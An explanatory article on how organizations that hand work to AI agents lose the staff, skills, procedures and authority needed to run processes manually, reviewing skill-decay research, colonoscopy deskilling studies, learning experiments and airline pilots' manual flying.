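# Loss of manual fallback capacity after organizations automate work with AI

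## What a manual fallback consists of

A manual fallback means running a process with people and ordinary tools when its AI component is unavailable or the organization has removed it. Any organization that depends on machines faces the problem of working without them, but the problem took a new form around 2025, when companies began to hand whole sequences of work to AI agents. These are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks on their own. A company that uses them this way may gradually lose the people, skills and written procedures it would need to do the same work without AI. Its fallback capacity is how much work of acceptable quality it could still do manually, and how soon it could start.

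### Spoiled food, before and after

The insurer Allianz handles many small claims in Australia for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. Customers can claim up to 500 Australian dollars under a home contents policy. These simple payouts could take four days or more because the same storms brought larger and harder claims that occupied the claims teams, according to Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing*. Since July 2025, seven AI agents have done most of the work. A planner agent starts the workflow, and a cyber agent handles data security. One agent checks that the policy covers the loss, another looks for a matching weather event, a third looks for signs of fraud, and a fourth calculates the payment. An audit agent summarizes these decisions for an employee, who decides whether to pay. The process takes less than five minutes up to that review.

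Suppose the agents stop working the morning after a cyclone. To pay the claims by hand, Allianz would need:

- Enough people. Say 3,000 claims arrive and each takes twenty minutes by hand (both numbers are invented). That is 1,000 hours of work, or a full week for 25 people.
- People who can do the task unaided. Someone who has spent two years reading the audit agent's summaries has had practice at reading summaries, and much less at checking a policy for exclusions or noticing that a claim looks odd.
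- Procedures that a person can follow. The old manual has to exist still, and it has to match the current policy wording. The prompts and thresholds that steer the agents may be of little use to a claims handler.
- Working tools and access rights, such as a screen for entering a payout, a login for the weather records and permission to open the customer's file. These tend to disappear quietly once nobody uses them.
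- Authority to switch. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that the EU AI Act requires human overseers to be able to intervene, override a system and disregard its outputs. That covers stopping the agents. Somebody must also be entitled to pull 25 people off other claims and accept the delay there.

The scarcest of these limits how fast people can do the work. If 25 people are free but only ten have working logins, the backlog takes two and a half weeks to clear, the same as if only ten were free.

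Allianz could probably still handle this particular process manually. It presents the project as a way to free staff for complex cases, so handlers who remember the manual routine are presumably still there. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, possible rejections go to experienced handlers, and employees are trained to challenge the AI's recommendations. Still, an employee who approves a payment practises only the last step. This kind of "human in the loop" keeps a person responsible for the outcome but does little to maintain anyone's ability to do the earlier steps. Allianz has gone further in German pet insurance, where it processed 49.7% of claims fully automatically in 2025 and human experts get the cases the system is uncertain about.

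### Outages and rollbacks

The fallback capacity a company needs depends on why the AI is unavailable. An outage is an unplanned and usually short loss of the AI. A rollback is a deliberate return to an earlier way of running the process, for example because the AI proved unsafe, and it may have no end date.

A one-day outage in spoiled-food claims hardly needs a fallback, because the claims can wait and customers used to wait longer. Calls to an ambulance dispatch center can't wait. After a rollback, staff have to handle the full volume of claims at normal quality, week after week. An organization can borrow 25 people for a week with some inconvenience, but to keep 25 people on claims permanently it has to hire or give up other work.

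A little algebra shows how differently a loss of skill affects output in the two events. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a worker who steps in when the AI fails, meets a case outside its domain or is unavailable. The paper separates the AI's capability $\alpha$, which is how much it gets done correctly when it works, from its probability of failure $\pi$. The worker's unaided output is $s$. If the AI does everything whenever it works and the worker does everything otherwise, expected output is $(1-\pi)\alpha + \pi s$.

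If a capable and reliable system has $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\pi = 0.01$, and the worker's unaided output falls by half, from 0.6 to 0.3, expected output drops from 0.897 to 0.894. No manager would notice that drop of about a third of one percent. After a rollback, $\pi$ is in effect 1, and the same loss of skill cuts output by half, from 0.6 to 0.3. These numbers are illustrative too. A company that has planned only for outages could therefore correctly conclude from its own figures that the lost skill hardly matters in an outage, but badly underestimate its effect after a rollback.

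Software engineers use "rollback" in a narrower sense, to mean putting back the previous version of a program, sometimes within minutes. This restores the code and possibly the data. But the old claims system also depended on handlers who knew its quirks, supervisors with a sense of what a normal claim looks like, and enough people on shift to match the volume, and reinstalling the program doesn't bring them back. Two researchers told Athow (2025, *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating...*) that an accounting firm they studied withdrew its automation software and then found that its accountants could no longer do core parts of the work.

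Some losses fit neither term well. One of those researchers, Joona Ruissalo, mentions OpenAI forcing its users to move from GPT-4 models to GPT-5. After a change like that, a prompt that had long given accurate results may stop doing so. The customer did not choose the change and cannot wait for it to pass.

### Bainbridge's argument

The standard explanation of why people become worse at stepping in comes from Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge starts with a system designer who considers the human operator unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator keeps the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, and also has to watch the machine and take over if it goes wrong.

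Taking over from an automated system requires practiced skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Physical skills fade without use, particularly the finer points of timing, so a once-experienced operator who has since only monitored the process may perform like an inexperienced one. When an operator has to take over, something is also probably wrong with the process, which calls for more skill than normal operation does.

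Bainbridge made a similar argument about knowledge. People recall quickly what they use often, and operators come to understand a plant only by using that knowledge and seeing the results. They retain little from classroom teaching without practice. The first people to supervise an automated plant had once run it by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the systems of her day were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. So a fallback that works well in the first few years after automation is weak evidence that it will work in year fifteen, because the people who step in during those early years learned the job by doing it manually.

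Bainbridge argued that written procedures are not enough because they cannot cover every possibility, so the operator has to fill in what they leave out. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them into the system to supply intelligence. Automation also removes the easy parts of the job, which can make the difficult parts more difficult. Her last irony is that the automated systems that need human intervention least often may need "the greatest investment in human operator training", since their operators get almost no practice from the work itself.

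She also knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. The operators had the controls and evidently trusted their own skill, but they lacked permission to run the process manually. This is a good reason to count authority as a separate component.

Bainbridge's paper is five pages long and reports no experiment of its own; its argument rests on other people's studies of plants and cockpits. Its points about knowledge and successors seem to apply fully to an insurance office, but its points about timing matter less there. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing, and someone who must take over in seconds has no time for that. A claims handler can spend an afternoon looking things up, and Bainbridge herself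 concluded that people who are not under time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. An automated claims department may also employ far fewer people, a difficulty she had little reason to discuss because her operator stays in the control room whether or not the automation is running.

Mitchell and colleagues apply the same irony to AI agents, arguing that people who approve an agent's steps all day gradually lose the abilities they need to approve them sensibly. They consider the objection that such effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorize, in the middle of a plan that is already running. They also cite users' own reports of declining attention and an early brain-activity study, which is fairly thin support. But the objection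 has less force against worries about fallback than against worries about oversight, because someone may adapt very well to working with agents and still be no better prepared to do the work alone.

### How much work AI had taken over by late 2026

Most businesses had automated far less than Allianz had with its spoiled-food claims. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US establishments used AI, with the share above 60% among computing and publishing firms. But the survey counts a firm as a user whether its staff edit marketing copy with a chatbot or its AI agents settle claims overnight, and these uses have very different implications for manual fallback.

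*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the same survey for November 2025 to January 2026, found that 66% of firms using AI used it solely to help workers with tasks (augmentation). About 57% of users had brought it into three or fewer business functions, and only 2% of firms had made AI-related job cuts. Where AI is an aid, the fallback is largely the same employee working more slowly, although using an aid may also erode skills. Where agents run the process, the employee no longer takes part in most of the steps. The staffing figures are consistent with this difference. Firms that used AI across more functions were more likely to report decreases in employment, while workers' use of AI in their own tasks had no significant link to headcount after accounting for the number of functions and the firms' investment. This correlation does not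 establish that broader use caused the decreases.

Software is well ahead of the average. Singh and colleagues report that about three-quarters of new code at Google in 2026 came from AI and went to engineers for approval, up from about half in late 2025. On GitHub, AI agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) in March 2026. By September the share had passed 40%, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026). An engineer who reviews such drafts is somewhere between the two situations, because she still reads and judges code but writes less of it. The Census finding that most firms use AI only as an aid was nearly a year old by December 2026, and it may already understate how much agents do, since their share of first drafts on GitHub more than doubled in six months.

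### When a lost skill matters

Plenty of deskilling has done no lasting harm. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, gives the examples of archers displaced by gunpowder, scribes by the printing press and secretaries by the personal computer. The workers often suffered, but few people would want the old arrangements back. Publishers don't keep scribes in reserve, and if one press breaks down, the printer uses another. Keeping a skill alive takes money and working hours, which would be wasted on most of the skills that technology displaces. Esko Penttinen, the other researcher Athow interviewed, says that his team struggles with this argument. On this view, accountants should be analyzing invoices for managers instead of typing them in.

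He answers that the analysis suffers when nobody deals with the details, and that a skill that looks redundant today may not look redundant later. The second reason is the relevant one for fallback. A lost skill is a problem where the organization may need it again, and the size of the problem depends on how likely that is, how much harm the gap would do and how long people would take to relearn the work. Penttinen suggests that firms ask how likely they are to lose a tool suddenly, or to need an old skill again because their environment or strategy has changed. The printer's solution, a second machine, also works for AI if one supplier has an outage, but it fails if the company is withdrawing its AI because of a flaw that the alternatives share.

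Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, proposes in Communications of the ACM that society treat certain skills as "non-negotiable", among them checking a calculation and writing clearly. These skills are worth having, but they are too general to settle a claim or run a plant. Organizations have to decide process by process which specific skills to keep. The case for letting the skill go is fairly good for spoiled-food claims, because the sums are small, the checks are simple, and a new employee could probably learn them in days. The case is much weaker where a competent replacement takes years to train and the work cannot wait. A company in that position has to estimate, while the system is still running well, how likely it is to need the skill. At that stage, as Penttinen says of the accounting firm, there is no visible problem to put on anyone's agenda.

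## How fast people lose skills when AI does the task

A company deciding which skills to keep needs a rough idea of how quickly the others will fade. Psychologists have studied skill decay, the decline of skill through lack of use, since the early 1900s. In the usual experiment, they teach people a task, keep them away from it for weeks or months, and then test them again. Hardly any researchers have done this with work that AI has taken over, so the general research provides a first guess. A handful of AI studies, most from 2025 and 2026, suggest where that guess may be wrong.

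### Skills that people stop using altogether

Arthur and colleagues published the standard older meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) in 1998. They measured losses in standard deviations, a unit based on the ordinary spread between people. According to the summary in *Forgetting*, people had lost about 0.1 standard deviations less than a day after training, and 1.4 after more than a year without use. A loss of 1.4 takes an average performer down to about the 8th percentile of the group as it was after training. Losses were almost half a standard deviation larger for cognitive tasks than for physical ones, and about three times as large for accuracy as for speed. People also lost more when the test conditions differed from the training conditions, which matters for manual fallback because a company that returns to manual work after some years will rarely have the same screens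 and forms.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) pooled 1,344 results from 457 reports and estimated the loss per month:

| What the test measured | Loss per month without use, in standard deviations | Time until half the gains from training are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.08 | about 6.5 months |
| Speed | 0.06 | about 13 months |
| A mix of both | 0.06 | about 11 months |

At these rates, accuracy falls by about one standard deviation after a year without practice, compared with 1.4 in the older analysis. The difference between accuracy and speed is also much smaller than that analysis suggested. In the table, people take twice as long to lose half of their gain in speed as half of their gain in accuracy, partly because they seem to gain more speed in training and so have more to lose.

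These rates cover only skills with a motor component, such as inserting a breathing tube. The dissertation behind the 2025 analysis, Tatel's *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (2023), excludes tasks with a purely verbal output, such as reciting a recipe. Checking an insurance policy for exclusions mostly falls outside its scope too, so if cognitive skills decay faster, the table understates skill loss in office work.

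The monthly rate may be too pessimistic in another respect, because participants in such studies have often only just learned the task, while someone who has done a job for ten years has repeated it thousands of times. People who work with AI also rarely stop practising completely. The rate may not apply to workplaces at all, because *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a smaller meta-analysis of 35 manuscripts, found an average loss of 0.38 and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of disuse. Individual results also vary a great deal. *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, describes a 1948 experiment in which performance on perceptual-motor tasks had dropped significantly after a week. Tatel cites a study of medical students in which only 5% could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years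 after certification.

In a rollback, how fast people relearn a task may matter more than how much they forgot. People who once knew a task usually relearn it faster than beginners learn it, but there is no agreed figure for how much faster. One reason is that people can relearn during a retention test if it allows several attempts. The 2025 analysis lists separating forgetting from relearning among the things researchers still need to get right. Tatel mentions that soldiers who had gone without practice on tasks such as operating a tank's gunner position often did not recover the skill through simple refresher exercises.

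### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence on AI and skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark possible growths on the video. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures that find at least one adenoma, and a higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention.

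Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI colonoscopy tool in November and December 2021. The centres were in a trial that turned the tool on or off depending on the date, so doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these unaided colonoscopies with those from the three months before the centres introduced the tool. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after that, so that doctors had time to get used to the tool. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

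Before they began using the AI tool, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 procedures done without it (22.4%). This drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Detection rates fell at all four centres, though by very different amounts, and only four doctors improved.

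Differences between the earlier and later patients could have affected the result. More of the later patients were men (45%, up from 38%), which should have raised the detection rate because men tend to have more adenomas. The later patients were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. Statistical adjustment can account for both differences but not for missing information, and the records lack the reason for the examination for more than a third of the patients. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the spare capacity to take people from their waiting lists and did 1,382 procedures in the second period, with and without AI, up from 795. People from a waiting list may differ from earlier patients, and busier doctors may hurry. Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist at Stanford, points out in *Artificial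 Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study lacks withdrawal times (how long a doctor takes to pull the camera back while inspecting the bowel), which can strongly affect what a doctor finds. Zhou also thinks it is unclear whether all the later patients examined without AI were randomly assigned to that group.

Another figure makes it look likely that the patients or working conditions changed. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier. Yet in a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised the rate by about eight percentage points. They suspect that such trials exaggerate the benefit because exposure to AI has made the doctors in the control groups worse. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, or that the doctors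 had less time to look for them.

The secondary outcomes did not clearly fall. The average number of adenomas per procedure went from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop that chance could explain (p = 0.071). Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per procedure, and the doctors found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second. If the doctors got worse, they may have missed mainly small growths. But advanced adenomas are so rare that a study this size could easily fail to detect a change.

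Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist at Temple University, told GI & Hepatology News that his own detection rate might vary by 8% or more by chance with fewer than 100 procedures per doctor. This is a good reason to distrust the results for individual doctors, but a weaker objection to the pooled result, because the confidence interval already allows for chance. The uneven drop is more troubling. Detection rates fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women among the 19 doctors, and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men, a difference within the range of chance. Roughly two-thirds of the overall drop therefore comes from five people who started unusually high, and unusually high results tend to fall back even when nothing has changed. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility themselves for the centres with the highest starting rates.

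The journal later printed several letters about the study. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may be moving their attention to other things, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. That condition is critical for fallback, because a doctor whose attention has shifted still finds fewer growths when the AI is off. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov pointed out that the study did not count sessile serrated lesions, which look different from ordinary adenomas. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that including these lesions might make the effect larger. They also called their own study hypothesis-generating and asked for better studies to determine "whether this effect is genuine".

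Even if the effect is real, skill decay does not explain it well. The doctors did 648 unaided procedures in the second period, over 80% of the earlier number, and someone with nearly three decades of experience should not forget how to spot a growth while still practicing that much. A change in attention is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues assume something similar, that doctors who get used to the tool become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when a detection tool was running. A habit like that could form within weeks and might disappear as quickly once the tool is gone.

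### Later studies of detection tools

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed a Japanese centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its endoscopy units. The analysis included 4,712 matched patients, examined by 53 doctors (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). In procedures without AI, doctors who had previously found adenomas in at least 25% of patients kept improving, and doctors with lower rates showed no significant change.

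An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this the first robust evidence that long-term use of these tools does not deskill doctors. It also acknowledged that the data came from a single centre and that the research team included developers of the AI system. Over three years, ordinary learning could also hide a small loss of skill. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed out that in the same data, doctors working without AI found more large adenomas and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The letter attributes this to AI distracting doctors with trivial growths. If so, the unaided doctors had kept their skill at finding the growths that matter most. But so large a difference might also mean that sicker patients ended up in the rooms without AI despite the matching, which would make the other comparisons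 less reliable too.

A Norwegian trial comes closest to testing a rollback. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors perform 5,013 colonoscopies, first without an AI detection tool, then with it, and then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more. The six experienced doctors did so in 28.3% of procedures before using the tool, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the tool, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the start and the end.

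Pedersen and colleagues attribute the contrast with Poland to timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any deskilling may therefore fade once the tool is gone. This fits a lapse in attention, though the trial does not prove that explanation. The published rates cover the whole period after the removal, so a dip in the first week or two would be hard to see. The experienced doctors had also gained no measurable benefit from the tool, which suggests they never relied on it much.

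The Polish and Norwegian results are closer than they look. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the confidence interval still includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The Norwegian trial indicates that a large, lasting loss of skill is unlikely after some months with this kind of tool. It has little bearing on tools that do more of the task, since these doctors still steered the camera and looked at every image.

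### People who are still learning

The colonoscopy studies mostly concern deskilling, the loss of a skill a worker once had. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, describes deskilling as the easiest failure to notice, since earlier assessments show the person was once competent. There is no such record in cases of never-skilling, where a person fails to acquire a skill because a machine did the task during training, so researchers have to compare people who learned with AI to people who learned without it.

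In 2026, Shen and Tamkin ran an experiment with 52 software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. They randomly gave some of them an AI assistant for the task, then tested everyone without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that the AI group scored 17% lower, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010), and did not finish significantly faster. That puts the average AI user at about the 23rd percentile of the other group. Developers who had delegated the work to the AI scored lowest. According to *Brainrot* (2026), the weaknesses were in understanding concepts, reading code and debugging. A person taking over from a coding agent would need all three skills.

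Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial in which high school students practised mathematics with GPT-4. According to Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, students who had practised with the AI later did worse without it, and a version designed to guide them through problems partly prevented the harm.

The developers had never known the library, and the students were still practising the mathematics, so their low scores mean that they learned less than they would have otherwise. Neither experiment shows that AI makes workers lose skills, although people sometimes cite both as evidence of this. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then some could request AI help at either a low or a high cost, and finally everyone worked alone again. Between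 the first and last phases, average scores rose by 1.95 points for people without AI, 1.66 for those offered high-cost help and 1.32 for those offered low-cost help. The gap between the no-AI and low-cost groups is statistically weak (p < 0.10 on a one-sided test), and even if it is real, it shows slower learning rather than skill loss.

Liu and colleagues' own experiments fall in between, since they gave adults school-type fraction problems. Some participants had an AI assistant that supplied answers on request. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of these and the control group 74%. However, the researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems. This removed weak participants from the control group, while similar people in the AI group stayed in because the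 assistant gave them answers. The researchers fixed this in a second experiment by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap narrowed, with the AI group solving 71% and the control group 77%.

The session took about fifteen minutes, which is too short for participants to have forgotten how fractions work. Part of the gap is due to practice, because the control group had just worked through eleven problems unaided. Another part may be due to effort. In the first experiment, the AI group also skipped more problems once the assistant was gone, although the difference was not significant in the second. Participants received the same pay whether or not they solved anything, and an employee handling real claims during an outage would have better reasons to persist.

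How people used the AI seems to matter a lot. In the second experiment, participants who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But a study of new endoscopists fits the same pattern. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three doctors who had trained with a detection tool and three who had trained without one. In their first 1,000 unaided procedures each, the doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. With only three doctors in each group, individual talent could explain the difference. Still, the result is evidence against the view that learning with AI must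 produce weaker workers. The tool's help resembles a hint, because it marks a growth that the trainee can then see for herself, whereas an AI agent that returns a finished claim or program gives an answer.

Better performance with AI does not show that people can still do the task without it. *Brainrot* describes a trial of almost 1,000 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, in which those with access to AI did better across a set of data science tasks. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarizes an OECD review that found several studies in which better performance with AI brought no advantage once the AI was removed, and sometimes a disadvantage.

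Unlike forgetting, never-skilling (failing to learn a skill in the first place) has no monthly rate. Bainbridge's point about later operators implies that it spreads through a company as staff turn over.

### Experienced workers outside endoscopy

Evidence on experienced people in other professions is much thinner. In a study by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, with data from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. METR began a new productivity experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but a growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR (2026) now considers the new data an unreliable measure of how much AI speeds up work.

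This is evidence that developers are unwilling to work without AI, not that they are unable to. A developer may be able to write a program by hand but find it tedious, or may not want to fall behind colleagues for the sake of an experiment. In the earlier study, experienced developers completed tasks faster without AI than with it, even though they believed AI was speeding them up. So the wish to keep a tool is a poor guide to what someone can do without it. However, the earlier study's finding dates from early 2025, and both the tools and developers' habits have changed a great deal since.

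Unwillingness to do manual work still matters for fallback capacity. After a rollback, staff who dislike manual work may do it slowly or leave for a competitor that still has AI. They also get no practice while they avoid it, so unwillingness may gradually turn into inability. Unwillingness also makes deskilling harder to measure, because the people who have lost the most skill may be the most likely to refuse the test. A company could distinguish unwillingness from lost skill by paying a random sample of employees well for a week of unaided work and comparing the results with records from before the AI arrived. If their output matches those records, the company's problem is motivation.

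Other evidence from 2026 is suggestive at best. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes hospital staff who plan radiotherapy with an AI system. During a workshop, the researchers asked a couple of experienced planners to make a plan from scratch without it, and considered the result a vivid example of deskilling. The exercise was informal and did not measure how fast skills were lost. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times, while the share who treated AI as normal for regular work rose from 19.0% to 65.2%. The researchers write of skill erosion, but their evidence is people's confidence in solving problems, which can fall while skill stays the same. Surveys that question people only once are weaker evidence still. They link heavy AI use with poorer critical thinking, but this may be because people who dislike working things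 out use AI more.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review from July, found only industry usage data and self-reports for software engineering. No one seems to have published before-and-after measurements of lawyers' skills. The experience of the accounting firm that withdrew its automation software shows that skill loss can become serious, but the accountants were not tested regularly along the way, so it does not show how fast they lost their skills.

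### Weeks, months and years

If unaided performance drops within minutes or weeks after people start using AI, the likely cause is less attention or effort. A company might notice the drop on the first morning of an outage. The Norwegian results give some reason to expect that experienced staff would recover after the AI was withdrawn, at least if they had still been doing most of the task themselves.

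The meta-analyses give usable rates of skill loss over months for people who recently learned a task and then stopped doing it completely. Suppose an insurer trains a new employee to process claims manually and then moves her to approving the work of AI agents. If her skill at checking claims decays like the motor skills in the 2025 analysis, then in a little over six months she would lose half the accuracy she had gained. The loss might come sooner, since cognitive skills seem to fade faster. A colleague with ten years of experience processing claims manually would presumably keep the skill longer, but nobody has measured how much longer.

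There is no estimate of how fast experienced workers lose skills over several years. The Polish and Japanese doctors kept doing unaided procedures throughout, and the Norwegian ones used a tool that only marked growths on a screen, so none of them stopped doing the task. Staff in an office where agents have handled every step for three years have stopped doing the work, and how long they would need to become competent again is also unknown. The closest evidence comes from airline pilots, who have worked alongside automation for decades.

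## What aviation learned about keeping manual skills

The crew of a modern airliner can program the route before departure and let the automation control the aircraft from shortly after takeoff until landing. But the pilots must be able to take over at any moment, so researchers have tested how well they fly without automation, and regulators have tried to get them to practise.

### Sixteen pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator

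*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 pilots who flew Boeing 747-400s for US airlines. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, nearly three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and tracks the aircraft's progress along it. All 16 had trained thoroughly on basic instruments early in their careers.

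In a NASA simulator, the pilots flew routes stored in this computer, with three levels of automation. At the highest level, the autopilot flew the plane. At the middle level, pilots steered by hand, following a display called a flight director that shows which way to steer, while an autothrottle controlled engine power. At the lowest level, they controlled both steering and engine power themselves, using basic instruments. The table shows how often they missed an assigned speed by more than 10 knots, missed an altitude by more than 300 feet or strayed well off their path. A missed approach means breaking off a landing and climbing away.

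| Phase and type of error | Autopilot | By hand with flight director | By hand on basic instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, speed | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| Arrival, altitude | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Arrival, course | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Approach, speed | not tested | 0% | 6% |
| Approach, descent path | not tested | 0% | 13% |
| Missed approach, speed | not tested | 6% | 38% |
| Missed approach, course | not tested | 6% | 13% |

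During arrival and approach, the differences between the levels of help were not statistically significant. When pilots strayed from the descent path, they noticed quickly and broke off the landing. The only clear difference was in speed control during the missed approach, the busiest phase. (The paper's text swaps the two manual conditions, but its table and explanation both fit the version given here.) Casner and colleagues concluded that hand control was a little rusty but mostly intact, even though only two of the 16 pilots ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. That may be slightly generous, because with 48 assignments per cell, a rise in speed errors from 8% to 23% could be real and still not be statistically significant.

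The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight. For this part, they had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight management computer, which all of them had learned to do but none still practised. All but one could tune the equipment correctly, but they stopped checking the chart and lost track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which to break off the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one of the 16 pilots finished without a significant error.

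The researchers also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the system that would have warned of them. When one altimeter gave false readings, every pilot noticed something odd, but five never checked it against the other altimeters, and 12 drifted off their altitude. Only nine correctly diagnosed a faulty heading indicator. The worst fault was blocked airspeed sensors. Fifteen pilots eventually worked out what was wrong, but 15 also slowed so much that the control column shook to warn of a stall, in which the wings lose lift. For half the pilots this happened at least four times. Pilots whose airlines had them practise dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better, possibly because such training covers only a few familiar faults.

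Airline procedures already required crews to supervise the computer closely, for example by checking its descent calculations against their own rough estimates. This evidently did not keep their navigation skills sharp. About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were off the flight 20% of the time when the computer was navigating and 5% of the time when it wasn't. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suspect that these pilots had fallen out of the habit of following the flight. But pilots who daydream a lot may also be less careful, and a sample of 16 is too small to tell which explanation is right. The researchers suggested more practice or more active monitoring, though they doubted whether people can stay focused on a system that seldom fails.

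Nobody had tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, so the study infers a loss of skill from their early training and their later errors, and gives no rate of decay. A real copilot would also have caught some of the mistakes, but the one in the simulator was told not to offer advice.

### Recent practice and total experience

In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009), Ebbatson tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline. Each flew an approach and a missed approach in a simulator with one engine shut down, a crosswind, and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. Examiners judged that 78% flew at the standard the airline wanted and 22% were weaker but still tolerable. All the pilots had passed their annual licence check just before the test, so the sample excluded anyone who had failed, and everyone had just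 had some practice.

The pilots' total flying hours had no significant link with any aspect of their performance. But the number of manual approaches they had flown in the past month, from none to ten, was significantly linked with how steadily they held their speed (a correlation of 0.44, with more practice going with steadier speed). This matters for safety because poor speed control features in many accidents that investigators attribute to manual handling.

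Ebbatson also concluded that recent practice matters more than earlier experience on less automated aircraft. His evidence for this is weaker than it looks. He reports 12 significant links between performance and recent practice, and six between performance and career hours on manual aircraft, but his p-values imply that he used a more lenient, one-sided test for recent practice. Under the stricter test, recent practice has five significant links and career hours have six. The link between recent practice and steady speed remains significant, and career hours had no such link. They were related only to how pilots moved the controls, not to how closely the aircraft kept to its path.

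Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) provide better evidence in *Flying the Needles*. They had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a manual approach on basic instruments. Long-haul pilots did worse than short-haul pilots, and whether a pilot flew long-haul or short-haul predicted performance better than any other factor. Recent flight practice was also a significantly stronger predictor than total hours, hours on the aircraft type or time since flight school. According to Ebbatson, long-haul pilots make only six or eight flights a month, and each pilot is at the controls for only some of the landings. The short-haul pilots he tested typically flew four or more flights a day.

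Neither study assigned pilots at random to more or less practice. Skilled pilots may choose to fly by hand more often, and long-haul crews fly different aircraft and may differ in other ways. Long-haul pilots also lack practice partly because they make few landings, which would be true with any autopilot. Still, in both studies, a long career did not guarantee current skill. For a company that relies on AI agents, how recently an employee has done the work unaided is probably a better guide to fallback capacity than years of service.

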